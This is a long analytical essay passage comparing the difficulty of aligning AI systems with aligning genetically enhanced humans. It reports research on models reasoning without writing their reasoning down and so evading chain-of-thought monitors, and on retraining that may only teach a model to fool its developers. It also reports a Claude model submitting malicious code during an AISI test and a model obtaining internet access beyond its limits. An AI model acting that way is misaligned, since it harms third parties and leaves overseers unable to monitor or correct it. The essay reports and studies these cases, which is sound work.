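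By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined how several stages of development affect how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it does write. Better pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

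AISI has found much the same in the models it tests before release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted that the foundations of people's ability to oversee AI would erode unless somebody intervened. A follow-up by Taylor and colleagues in December found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning.

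Millidge's comparison should be between enhanced people with IQs of 300 and AI of similar ability, not the systems of 2025. If the trend continues, the written reasoning of such AI may reveal little.

Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity, which Lindsey considers increasingly urgent, or try to repair its written reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its eventual answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for three different reasons, and all three became easier to monitor. There is no comparable treatment for a person who has stopped confiding in anyone. Friends and relatives learn a good deal about someone's character over the years, but Millidge worries specifically about people who could deceive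 them.

### Controlling what the system learns from

Developers choose an AI system's training data. At first this is too much text for anyone to check in full, but later they write more and more of the material themselves. They can also keep a system in a simulated world for as long as they like. A child lives in the real world from the start, finds other sources of information, and may learn the opposite of what the teacher intended, as Millidge points out children commonly do when they recognise propaganda. An AI system that is only learning to imitate examples can't do this, because every adjustment brings it closer to the example. Millidge accepts that a system could do it under reinforcement learning.

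The evidence from 2026 on whether good training produces good behaviour is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the most encouraging results. According to Huxiu, training that included ethical reasons reduced the rate of misbehaviour in one test from 22% to 3%, whereas the usual method reduced it only to 15%. The paper also found that some lessons carried over to very different situations. The model behaved better after practice at advising people on ethical dilemmas, and stories about well-behaved AIs helped too. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

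Huxiu describes another Anthropic study with even larger effects. Teaching a model about the values its developers intended reduced misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations from 68% to 5% in one experiment and from 54% to 7% in another. After this training, the model needed 10 to 60 times less of the usual alignment data.

Yet Lindsey, writing at the same company seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since some methods can generalize well while many others fail. Together they suggest that control over the training data is less useful than it sounds when nobody can predict which training will generalize.

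Parents who explain their reasons instead of just giving orders may feel that Kutasov and colleagues have confirmed their approach. Developers aren't obviously better teachers than parents, but they can train the same model in several ways and compare the results, which nobody can do with a child.

### Stopping, restoring and correcting the system

Developers can do this because they can save a model at any point, make copies, and train each copy differently. They can also stop a model, return it to an earlier state, or merge copies that were trained differently. Millidge notes that nobody can do any of this with a brain without advances that would amount to uploading a mind to a computer. Freezing someone might count as a pause, but it wouldn't return them to an earlier state.

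Millidge also argues that AI is easier to correct directly. If researchers find a harmful concept inside a model, they can try to edit it out. If they can't find one, they can still train the model against the behaviour they dislike, which adjusts every part of the model that contributes to it. The closest equivalent for a person would be to stimulate the brain's reward system whenever the person behaved well or badly. Millidge expects this to be much cruder, and most people would condemn anyone who tried it.

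Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how effective retraining can be. They had AI agents try to correct ten common faults in a model, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, measured the result and tried again. The best methods greatly reduced the faults, and the improvement held up on tests the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents.

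The title includes the words "well-characterized" because Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers could already measure, so the agents always had a score to improve. A model that concealed its bad values would provide no such score. Millidge sees the same difficulty in retraining a model until its bad behaviour disappears, since developers may have removed the behaviour or may only have taught the model to fool them.

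Stopping a model also works in practice, though it interrupts development. Huxiu reports that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on some of its most advanced models for two weeks in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most advanced models when another model obtained limited internet access, and it cancelled a release planned for October. Nobody could pause a class of enhanced teenagers this way. But OpenAI acted after the models had done something wrong, and a pause doesn't help with a problem nobody has noticed.

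### Twenty years for a result

The most important difference may be the speed of feedback. A half-hour training run can show whether a change to a model has worked, while a change to an embryo's genome takes about twenty years to show its full effect on an adult's character. In that time, a single processor could complete about 350,000 such runs in sequence. Someone who began a genetic experiment in 2030 and used each result to design the next would have finished three rounds by 2090.

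Parents and teachers would notice some problems early, such as cruelty in a six-year-old. Millidge counts this as an advantage, because the first enhanced births would give everyone else ten or twenty years' warning and some early evidence. But how someone treats classmates is weak evidence of how they will use great power. Clinics also might not wait for the first cohort to grow up. If they kept producing children every year, about twenty more cohorts would exist by then, perhaps all with the same flaw.

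Millidge considers what society could do if a tenth of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant psychopaths plotting to take over. It could execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them, but Millidge thinks each option leads quickly towards dystopia. By contrast, most people have few qualms about switching off or retraining an AI system, although Millidge allows that they may be wrong about this.

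Existing law is a partial answer. Courts already punish conspiracies, whoever the conspirators are, so they would not need special powers to punish enhanced people who conspire. But courts in a free country will not imprison someone for having a bad character. This limit is moral, so better brain scanners or better genetics would not remove it, and most people would want to keep it. Society would therefore have to wait for enhanced people with bad values to act, or at least to start planning, and by then they might be hard to stop.

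### One model and many people

A developer who has aligned one model can make as many copies as needed. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Enhanced people would all differ, so somebody would have to align each of them separately. Millidge thinks even clones raised in very similar homes would differ, because chance affects how every brain develops.

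Identical copies make testing much easier, since whatever developers learn about one copy applies to the rest. But the same weights can behave differently in different circumstances, as Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts implies, so developers have to align a model in every situation where someone might use it. Companies also keep replacing their models and have to check each new one.

Copying an AI also copies any flaw its developers missed. Variation among people makes enhancement harder to design, but it protects everyone else, because if some enhanced people turned out badly, others with equal ability might notice and stop them. This protection would be weaker if the same clinic or movement had shaped them all. Uniformity therefore seems to be a drawback of AI as well as an advantage.

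### Values learned from culture

Millidge rejects two beliefs often held by people who favour enhancement over AI, that only a human mind can really have human values and that humans have some direct access to them that no training data could convey. In Millidge's view, the values that people most want AI to have, such as fairness and concern for strangers, are mostly cultural. Societies developed them because groups need cooperation, and pass them on largely through language. A child growing up outside any society would not arrive at them. Innate drives also contribute, but they often conflict with these values, and people spend much of their moral effort resisting those drives.

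If values exist mainly in language, a system that learns from language can learn them. Millidge points out that language models already have a strong grasp of contemporary morality and can apply it to somewhat unfamiliar cases. Developers could then train an AI system that follows people's stated ideals and lacks the selfish drives that make those ideals hard for humans to live up to.

Knowing what is right does not guarantee acting on it. For example, during a test by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, but it kept attacking in the replays even when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Later Claude models attacked less.

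The cultural view also gives more reason to expect enhanced people to be aligned than Millidge suggests. If children learn morality from stories, conversation and the example of others, enhanced children could learn it the same way, and probably faster. A child selected as an embryo still grows up in a family and a society. Millidge would presumably answer that enhanced children would still have selfish drives, and would be better than other children at seeing through what adults tell them. So the difference between AI and people depends on those drives, and on whether other innate dispositions, such as affection, make up for them.

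Millidge also does not think that human values have been stable. People in most past societies would have regarded today's values as a terrible decline. Their descendants see progress, but an AI system whose values had changed would not think it had gone wrong either. Anyone who trusts enhanced people to reach the right values, whatever those turn out to be, needs a reason not to trust AI to do the same.

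### Human values in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, made a related argument in 2018 about "human safety problems". Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. People may behave sensibly only in a small, poorly defined range of situations, and badly almost everywhere else. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page that collects statements of the idea, quotes a description of the human being as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands".

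Dai was thinking mainly of people who have powerful AI to help them. Such AI might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent entertainment they could not resist or, while sincerely trying to help, produce very persuasive but wrong moral arguments. Other people's AI might manipulate them on purpose. Dai thinks the manipulator has the easier task, because it can check whether its target has adopted the new values, whereas a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

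One of Dai's examples shows how quickly moral intuitions stop giving clear answers. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it acceptable for the player to switch the game off? What if the player saves it first but never intends to restart it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game on the same machine? Leaving the game on as a precaution is not obviously right either, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

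In the discussion that followed, one person objected that instincts are the real safeguard, because believers in a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people still have a gut feeling that they shouldn't. Another thought that explicit reasoning had coped well with a world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai partly accepted both points and suggested that instinct and reasoning check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai mentioned Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others.

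The argument applies directly to enhancement. A participant in the same discussion restated Dai's idea by saying that anyone who gained a lot of power, or became able to think much faster, might well do something that others would consider bad. Value drift is the obvious danger for an adult who suddenly becomes far more intelligent, but even someone who had been that way since childhood would have instincts that evolved in people with ordinary abilities. Such a person could construct moral arguments whose mistakes nobody else could find. Several enhanced people who disagreed with each other would be a useful safeguard, which is another reason to value variation among them.

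Dai's argument is weaker for people slightly smarter than Einstein, who would face few choices that no human has faced before. It also doesn't support trusting AI instead, because it starts from failures that are common in machine learning. Dai does hope that AI designed from the start to be safe could help people reflect better, or even take over some power from people who are probably unsafe, but developers would have to solve AI alignment first.

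### More tools or an easier problem

The six advantages are mostly in the tools available, since developers can do more to AI than anyone can do to people. AI may still be no easier to align, because that also depends on how much there is to correct.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct. But its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic has every tool on Millidge's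 list, but its models appear to be safe mainly because they can't do enormous damage, which is much the same reason that most people with bad values are fairly harmless.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system would have a 50% chance of having bad values if nobody intervened, and that developers' tools cut that chance by nine-tenths, to 5%. An enhanced person with a 2% chance of having bad values would be safer than the AI system even if nobody could reduce that chance, but a person with a 10% chance would be riskier. Comparing the two therefore requires an estimate of how likely each is to have bad values without intervention, as well as how much the available tools can reduce that likelihood.

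If each of a million enhanced people had a 2% chance of having bad values, about 20,000 of them would. The 5% chance for AI applies to all copies together, so either every copy would have bad values or none would. Which is worse depends largely on whether the other 980,000 enhanced people could keep the 20,000 under control.

Millidge therefore goes too far in saying that researchers have no hope of aligning people if they cannot align systems that they designed and can pause, copy and edit. Parents have none of the six advantages, and most children still grow up to treat other people tolerably well. But ordinary children don't become vastly more capable than everyone who might restrain them, so how they turn out is weak evidence about radical enhancement.

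It is also unclear how hard AI alignment will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that if the problems are well beyond those methods, things look rather grim for everyone. Millidge's comparison depends on the more hopeful view.

Millidge concedes that human alignment has the one advantage of more time, because highly enhanced people would probably not transform the world until the last decades of this century. By then researchers may understand much better how genes and upbringing affect behaviour, and philosophers may have a clearer idea of what to aim for. But Millidge thinks the extra time would help only in a narrow range of futures. If neuroscientists learned to read, save and edit brains as developers do with AI models, they could probably also upload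 a human mind or build an AI system that works like a brain, so nobody would need to breed enhanced people.

Plenty of useful work can be done without a breakthrough, though the most ambitious tools may need one. For example, researchers could study how very able children turn out.

Even if Millidge is right that enhanced people would be harder to align, that alone wouldn't justify giving human alignment more money, because each pound might achieve less. The cheapest way to avoid creating millions of enhanced people with unknown values would be to create a few hundred first and wait until they had grown up before creating the rest.

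## The case that enhanced humans would share our values by default

The advantages Millidge lists in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) are ways of testing and correcting a mind, and they matter less if the mind needs little correction. Many people who favour enhancement think enhanced humans would need very little, because they would still be people, and most people get along tolerably with others.

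### Starting from acceptable motives

*Superintelligence* (2014) lists four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. One, which Bostrom calls "augmentation", is to take a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more capable. The others are to write the values down in full, to restrict the system to modest goals, and to tell it to work out what people would want if they thought about it for long enough.

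The attraction of enhancing humans is that nobody has to define their values. Bostrom illustrates the difficulty of doing so with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A robot would need a way to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few, and to decide whether stopping a sadist from tormenting his victim harms the sadist. Decent people deal with such questions without a definition of harm, and presumably still would if they were more intelligent.

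Bostrom had augmentation in mind for enhanced people, implants, whole organisations and brain emulations, which are copies of a particular brain running on a computer. It doesn't work for a newly built AI, which has no acceptable motives to preserve. He expects the method to look better as people lose hope in the alternatives.

But human motivation is complicated, evolved and poorly understood, and Bostrom warns that it might become corrupted when a person's "cognitive engine blasts into the stratosphere". An imperfect emulation could keep someone's intellect and lose part of their personality. Biological enhancement might also subtly affect motivation, though perhaps less. The project's sponsors would struggle to get any guarantee about what the finished mind wanted, and Bostrom thinks a mathematically well-specified AI might be easier to inspect than such a mind.

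Participants in the book's online reading group discussed this worry in *Superintelligence 14*. One noted that brain injuries can dramatically change a person's character, and thought that extra abilities might likewise upset whatever keeps the mind under control. That participant would rather augment an engineered AI after years of testing, because its makers could trace its values. This preference is harder to justify now, because developers still can't reliably trace an AI's values.

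Most routes to much higher intelligence start with embryos, which have no motives yet and so fit Bostrom's description only loosely. Parents would be relying on a nearly ordinary human genome and a more or less ordinary upbringing, a combination that has usually produced acceptable motives. The question for adults is therefore whether good values survive a large increase in ability, while for embryos it is whether this combination still produces acceptable motives after someone has changed it.

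### "Pre-aligned" researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the book's online supplement, proposes that enhanced researchers could work out how to build superhuman AI safely, and flatly denies that such researchers would pose a major alignment problem.

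The supplement argues that enhanced humans would share our values because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. It says humans come "pre-aligned", and that the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives as the rest. It contrasts them with AI, which would have very different thoughts and motives even if its makers had trained it to sound human. The enhanced researchers would also need to be only one or two steps smarter than Einstein or von Neumann. At that level they might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting unworkable ideas to succeed. They would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger.

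This reassurance applies only to a narrow range of ability. The researchers have to be clever enough to solve AI alignment, which nobody has done so far, but similar enough to other people to keep ordinary values. People with exceptional ability and ordinary values may well be possible, since Einstein was unusual mainly in what he could do rather than in what he wanted, but nobody knows whether they could solve alignment.

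The supplement accepts that there may still be an alignment problem in a "weak sense", because members of any group have their own interests and may not do what the group is supposed to do. It expects this to be manageable provided the researchers start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. It also calls worry about a power grab "entirely reasonable".

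Meeting these conditions would take a fair amount of human alignment work, because someone has to judge who is altruistic, decide how fast is too fast, and design the institution. The "weak" problem could also be very serious here, because the group would be building a superintelligence, and if it obeyed them, they could have more power than anyone in history. A researcher who was altruistic only while colleagues were watching would seem to meet the first condition but would be especially dangerous to hire.

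Embryos can't meet the first condition, but an institution could still choose among enhanced people once they had grown up. This would protect the project but not society, which would still include the people the institution rejected.

According to the supplement, a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the plan requires AI development to stop first and isn't meant to win a race against AI companies. Without a halt, AI may determine the outcome before anyone has to trust these researchers with anything.

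### The argument from similarity

The supplement mostly asserts that similar brains will have similar values. Kaarel, a contributor to LessWrong, turns this into an explicit argument in a reply to Millidge, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A mind's values vary fairly smoothly with how the mind is built.
2. Individual people who grow up in present societies have pretty good values.
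3. Therefore, somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will still have pretty good values.

Kaarel makes the same argument about humanity as a whole. AI would differ from present people far more than equally capable enhanced humans would, in both structure and origin, so the argument is much less reassuring about AI.

Kaarel also compares good values to a target drawn around where an arrow landed. The obvious way to hit it again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way. In this analogy, human values count as right largely because humans have them, so the argument will reassure only people who accept that standard.

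Kaarel takes the idea as far as a scenario in which enhanced humans form their own state under a giant dome and pollute or flatten everything outside to make room for automated factories, killing everyone else. Kaarel calls this very bad, but adds that "it would still be a human future, and that's pretty important". Even if Kaarel is right about that, people can have thoroughly human values and still be badly misaligned with everyone else.

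Kaarel's other reasons are more about welfare. Most people consider it very bad to kill anyone, or to take so much from them that they can no longer live decently. Particular steps in human evolution made people nicer to unrelated strangers. Empathy also comes more easily between similar beings. Enhanced people would join existing communities and institutions, which would give them a reason to keep those going. These reasons suggest that enhanced people would treat others well as long as they saw them as their own kind. People have often treated animals, and sometimes other peoples, much worse than their neighbours.

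### Do small changes in a mind make small changes in its values?

Smoothness means that if two minds differ by a distance d, their values differ by at most L × d, where L is a constant. The conclusion that enhanced humans would share our values follows only if L × d is small, and nobody has measured L or d. If L is large, values can be smooth and still change a great deal over a short distance. The argument also depends on what d measures.

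The premise looks doubtful if it refers to genetic similarity. Any two people have nearly identical DNA, yet some people are saints and others are murderers. A mutation in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, which often makes people irritable or apathetic. Small chemical changes can matter too. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease have made a minority of patients compulsive gamblers. A participant in *Superintelligence 14* claimed that up to a third of US prison inmates have a neurological condition that impairs the frontal cortex or the amygdala, but gave no source.

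Most of these examples involve something going wrong in a brain, whereas enhancement is supposed to make brains work better. Embryo selection only picks among children the parents could have had anyway, so the chosen embryo differs from the others about as much as ordinary siblings differ. Few families find one child's values alien, so the smoothness premise seems safe enough for a single round of selection.

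Small changes can add up over many rounds of enhancement. As an invented example, suppose each round shifts people's average concern for others by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the directions are random, ten rounds will typically produce a total shift of about a third of a standard deviation. If the shifts all go the same way, because variants that raise test scores also affect concern for others, the total will be one standard deviation. A downward shift of that size would raise the proportion of people as callous as today's most callous 1% to about 9%, while an upward shift would cut it to about 0.04%. We can't predict the direction from enhanced humans' similarity to us.

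Kaarel's conclusion applies only to people who are "somewhat modified", so it doesn't cover Millidge's millions of people with IQs of 300. But Kaarel wants to keep increasing human abilities for at least the next hundred years, which leaves time for many small steps.

Distance could also be cultural, and Millidge considers culture the main source of people's values. An enhanced child from an ordinary town would be fairly close to everyone else culturally, but so would a language model. Kaarel accepts that people and AI share a meaningful amount of culture, but replies that making an AI is still "creating some totally new guy".

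Someone who replied to Kaarel would try to limit how much the enhanced humans differ from the original person. They would feel fine about retiring and handing the future to about ten clones of themselves, enhanced by two to four standard deviations. Editing different variants in each clone would make it less likely that the clones all went wrong in the same way. This is a clever precaution, but everyone else would be living under clones of someone they don't know.

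The same person suggested looking for shifts in values among people who already exist. If greater intelligence leads people to strange values, the values that emerge at puberty should vary more than those formed in early childhood, and perhaps vary even more in cleverer people. Researchers could test this by comparing identical twins. The study would be fairly cheap, but the results would be hard to interpret because puberty changes many things besides intelligence.

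### How good are people to begin with?

Kaarel's other premise is that present people have pretty good values. People on LessWrong have argued about this at least twice.

*Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* is a post about whether gene editing could set off an intelligence explosion in people. It raises the worry that the necessary edits might change or destroy human values, and so lead to the same disaster as a hostile AI, but caused by beings descended from humans. One commenter answered that alignment was "basically not a problem at all" for genetically engineered humans, who would be no less ethical than normal children. Another commenter, Maxim, thought it unlikely that gene editing could change intelligence without affecting anything else.

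The first commenter then made the weaker claim that the problem was not much greater than the one people already face with their own children. The commenter added that any side effects would probably be small and might even be good, since Einstein and von Neumann "seemed pretty normal, as far as values were concerned". Someone objected that neither man was close to superintelligent, and that statistical guarantees start to fail as selection becomes stronger. The first commenter accepted this but still considered the danger smaller than with machines.

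Von Neumann is an odd example to use here, because around 1950 he favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Many less gifted people agreed with him, so this is hardly evidence that genius had warped his values. But he advised the government on atomic bombs, and ordinary values are not very reassuring in someone with that role.

People put an enormous amount of work into their children's values, through two decades of parenting, schools, religious teaching and, in the last resort, the police. Even if enhanced children were no worse than others, somebody would have to do all this for them too, and might have to do some of it differently.

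In the other argument, a supporter of enhancement guessed that 99% of people are benevolent or at least neutral, meaning that they wouldn't actively harm others even given the choice. Critics cited the world wars and genocides of the twentieth century, and one expected at least 20% of Americans to support efforts to harm that critic's friends and allies, for example by voting for such efforts. The two sides were partly counting different things, since very few people attack anyone themselves but many will vote for a government that does. The number of violent individuals is therefore a poor guide to what a group of enhanced people might do.

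Another critic suggested that powerless people are nice because they have to be. AI researchers don't trust a system just because it behaves well in a sealed test, and perhaps nobody should trust people on similar evidence. Suppose 99 out of 100 people behave well, but nine of them do so only because they would otherwise lose their jobs, friends or liberty. If enhancement freed everyone from those consequences, the proportion behaving badly would rise from 1% to 10% without any change in values.

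Many of the bad rulers in history who seem to support this objection fought or schemed for their position, so they are an unrepresentative sample. Hereditary monarchs are a better comparison for enhanced children, who would also owe their advantages to birth. Some were dutiful and others monstrous, and their subjects were usually better off once a parliament could refuse their demands.

The supporter replied that a brilliant, ambitious and disagreeable person might become a big commercial player, but couldn't kill everyone single-handed as an AI might. The critic answered that enhanced people could find and befriend each other, so they wouldn't be acting alone. The trouble they caused would look like ordinary human conflict, with more brainpower behind it. Both eventually agreed that the problem deserved attention. The supporter denied only that it was a reason to hold back, and wanted enhancement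 as fast as safety allowed. So even someone who thinks 99% of people are harmless can see a case for some work on human alignment.

The person with the ten clones thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people turned out to be psychopaths, though 10% would be "a bit high". In their view, the other enhanced people could deal with them, and even the psychopaths would want someone to solve AI alignment.

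Good values may also change over time. If values have drifted throughout history, as Millidge believes, it is hard to say what would count as enhanced people going wrong. Kaarel argues that some changes would still be wrong. If a machine replaced human society and filled the universe with molecular squiggles, that wouldn't show that people had wanted squiggles all along. But if people reflected carefully, understood more, became better versions of themselves and then chose squiggles, they might be right to. Millidge objects that nobody can show that past changes were progress of this kind, because there is no alternative history to compare them with. Both points seem right. Changing one's mind for good reasons differs from having someone else change it, but people may not be able to tell which has happened to them.

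### Can self-knowledge keep values steady?

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, another LessWrong post, gives a reason to think that enhanced adults could notice unwelcome changes in their own minds. It argues that people with brain implants, unlike the developers of an AI system, can observe the mind they are trying to steer from the inside. If an implant improved introspection along with intelligence, its user would get better at noticing such changes as their mind became more complicated.

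The post considers several ways a mind can get stuck. Someone with depression may want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but not know how. A patient with an electrode deep in the brain discovered that it produced erotic pleasure and kept pressing the button, neglecting every obligation. The post argues that most such traps are not very dangerous to others, because they leave people less capable. Lower empathy for outsiders is more worrying, because it doesn't disable anyone and most people have some inborn tendency towards it.

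An implant would also have to leave its user able to introspect. The post suggests that the artificial part should translate its activity back into ordinary brain activity every few steps. Candidates would need long careers of helping others, a talent for introspection, and good reports from friends and relatives. Several people would be enhanced together to reduce the risk of one person drifting alone in a strange direction. The post states that it has no tools for traps that nobody can predict.

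The main weakness of this argument is that self-knowledge protects whatever values a person already has. A fanatic who could detect and suppress every doubt would become more fixed in their beliefs. People are also often wrong about their own motives, and a cleverer person may get better at inventing excuses as well as at seeing through them. The post also defines stable values in an alarming way, as something like a disposition to carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would give humanity time to reflect on what it wants. Anyone willing to take such a step for everybody needs to be right, because other people might not be able to stop or reverse it.

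One commenter argued that kindness without a specific commitment to existing people could turn into some form of utilitarianism, and that nearly every form would approve of using those people's atoms for something else. The commenter would therefore look for people who have kept promises to their own detriment when they expected no reward. The post's author doubted that a kind mind would use people this way, since "killing isn't particularly kind to most people", but agreed that commitment matters and had no principled way to select for it.

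In notes on the same subject, the commenter suggested love, friendship and democracy as examples of commitments that survive a lot of growth. The comparison is limited because an enhanced person would have to go on caring about people who could no longer be intellectual partners. Many adults do this with a parent who has dementia, which may be the most encouraging precedent.

Family ties could also help across generations. A participant in *Superintelligence 14* pointed out that parents don't usually want children who would kill them. Enhanced parents would presumably feel the same, so each generation would have a reason to make the next one care about those who came before. But this might not protect the unenhanced for long. They would eventually be roughly distant cousins of the enhanced, and people can love their parents while feeling nothing in particular for distant cousins.

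### How close are two people's values?

These arguments assume that people's values, though different, are close enough. In *An even deeper atheism*, subtitled "Who isn't a paperclipper?", Carlsmith (2024) asks whether this is true. A paperclipper is an imaginary AI that turns the whole world into paperclips.

Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's thesis that value is fragile. If a very powerful mind pursues slightly wrong values to the extreme, the result may be almost worthless. *Superintelligence 14* compares this to getting one digit of a phone number wrong. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, by lukstafi, summarises Carlsmith as reasoning that the standard for alignment is then exacting, which raises the question of how much humans' values differ from one another.

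For example, one person may think that happiness is all that matters, and another may think a good life also needs freedom, friendship and some difficulty. Today they might vote the same way and give to the same charities. With enough time to reflect and unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with what Bostrom calls "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The second would think this destroyed nearly everything worthwhile.

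This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who defends both the fragility of value and human enhancement. If slightly different values are fatal, ordinary differences between people should worry him too. If slightly different values are not fatal, an AI that had learned human morality imperfectly might also be good enough. The supplement's answer would be that an AI's motives will be alien rather than slightly off, and that enhanced researchers will stop far short of the extremes at which small differences matter. That answer works for a team slightly smarter than Einstein, at least while it is doing research. But the same team would then choose the aims of a superintelligence, which could take small differences in the team's values to the extreme.

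A comment in the discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* argues that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for everyone already here, each additional human would make the rest worse off. The commenter doubts that the Earth would be better, even from a selfish point of view, with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The extra people have their own values, but they also trade, invent things and keep agreements.

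So far, though, newcomers have arrived as babies with ordinary abilities, and none could outwit everyone else. Most people also pursue their ideals half-heartedly, and their conflicting efforts largely cancel out. Enhancement would make people better at getting what they want, so disagreements that do little harm now could become dangerous even if nobody's values changed.

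## The case against designing other people's values

If enhancement makes ordinary disagreements more dangerous, parents or governments may want to choose enhanced people's values as well as their intelligence. Some philosophers think this would be wrong even if it worked reliably and every enhanced child grew up considerate and harmless, because nobody should settle in advance what another person will care about.

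### Grown or made

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003). He worried about "a liberal eugenics regulated by supply and demand", in which parents rather than the state would choose children's genes. Members of a free society treat each other as equals, each responsible for their own life. Habermas doubted that people could see themselves as equal to designers who had fixed part of their nature before they could object.

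Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds two arguments in Habermas's book, one of them about parents' expectations. Parents who choose genes for musical talent presumably hope for a musician. A child who would rather be a carpenter still has the genes chosen with that hope. Habermas accepts that many children will like what their parents chose, but the others remain tied to "rejected but irreversible third party intentions".

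Habermas's other argument uses the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the fact that each person begins by being born. Family and society do a great deal to form everyone's character, but he argues that people can still think of themselves as authors of their own lives because something about them came from chance and existed before society influenced them. If parents chose that as well, the child would have no starting point free of other people's wishes.

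Supporters of enhancement often reply that parents shape their children anyway. Habermas answers that a child can argue with a parent but not with a gene. He allows genetic treatment of serious disease, since doctors can presume that anyone would consent to escape an extreme evil, but they can't presume consent to a change that serves other people's goals.

Human alignment has trouble meeting this condition because its main purpose is to protect other people. Parents who select for intelligence can at least say they are doing it for the child. Preventing severe psychopathy might count as treatment, although a psychopath might be content with his character.

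Pugh points out a tension in Habermas's view. If people need a genome that nobody chose, gene therapy deprives them of it just as enhancement does. Habermas could say that therapy imposes no values, but health is a value, and some deaf parents don't regard deafness as an affliction. *Existentialism and My 'Postwolf' Dachshund* adds that parents decide about schooling, religion and medical treatment without working out what the child would have consented to. Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* notes that Habermas accepts an awkward consequence of his view, that it is also wrong to train a small child so hard at tennis that the child is fit for nothing else. This makes his view more consistent but suggests that the harm lies in closing off a child's choices, by whatever means.

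The argument from natality is also weak against embryo selection. When parents pick one embryo from ten, chance has still assembled its genome. If they had picked another, a different child would have been born, so the chosen child has little reason to complain of being altered. Genes also determine personality only loosely, so chance still plays a large part in it. The argument about expectations is stronger, but it depends on how the parents behave, and parents of unmodified children can be just as overbearing.

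Designing people's values also raises a practical problem. Some enhanced people might discover that others had chosen their conscience to keep them harmless, and might then distrust it or try to get rid of it. Those clever enough to be dangerous would be the most likely to succeed in getting rid of it.

### Freedom to do wrong

John Harris's dispute with Persson and Savulescu was partly about freedom. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that even God could not have left people free while making it impossible for them to fall. People often fail to do what they know is right. Harris writes that "There is no virtue in doing what you must," so a treatment that ended such failures would also end virtue.

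Harris supports making people better by teaching children right from wrong, getting them to imagine being on the receiving end of what they do, and giving them a broad education. Racism, for example, usually involves false beliefs, and Harris credits education, public disapproval and legislation with greatly reducing it over the past hundred years. He doubts that a drug could target racism as selectively, because one that weakened people's aversion to other races might also weaken their aversion to murderers.

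Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would leave people free on both of two views of free will. If people can be free even when causes fully determine their actions, enhancement only changes the causes, so that people more often do what they think is right. If a free choice is one that nothing fully determines, enhancement can't fully determine it either. An enhanced person would find cruelty impossible only in the way that decent people already do. In a later paper, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they add that women generally have a greater capacity for sympathy than men, and that nobody thinks women are less free.

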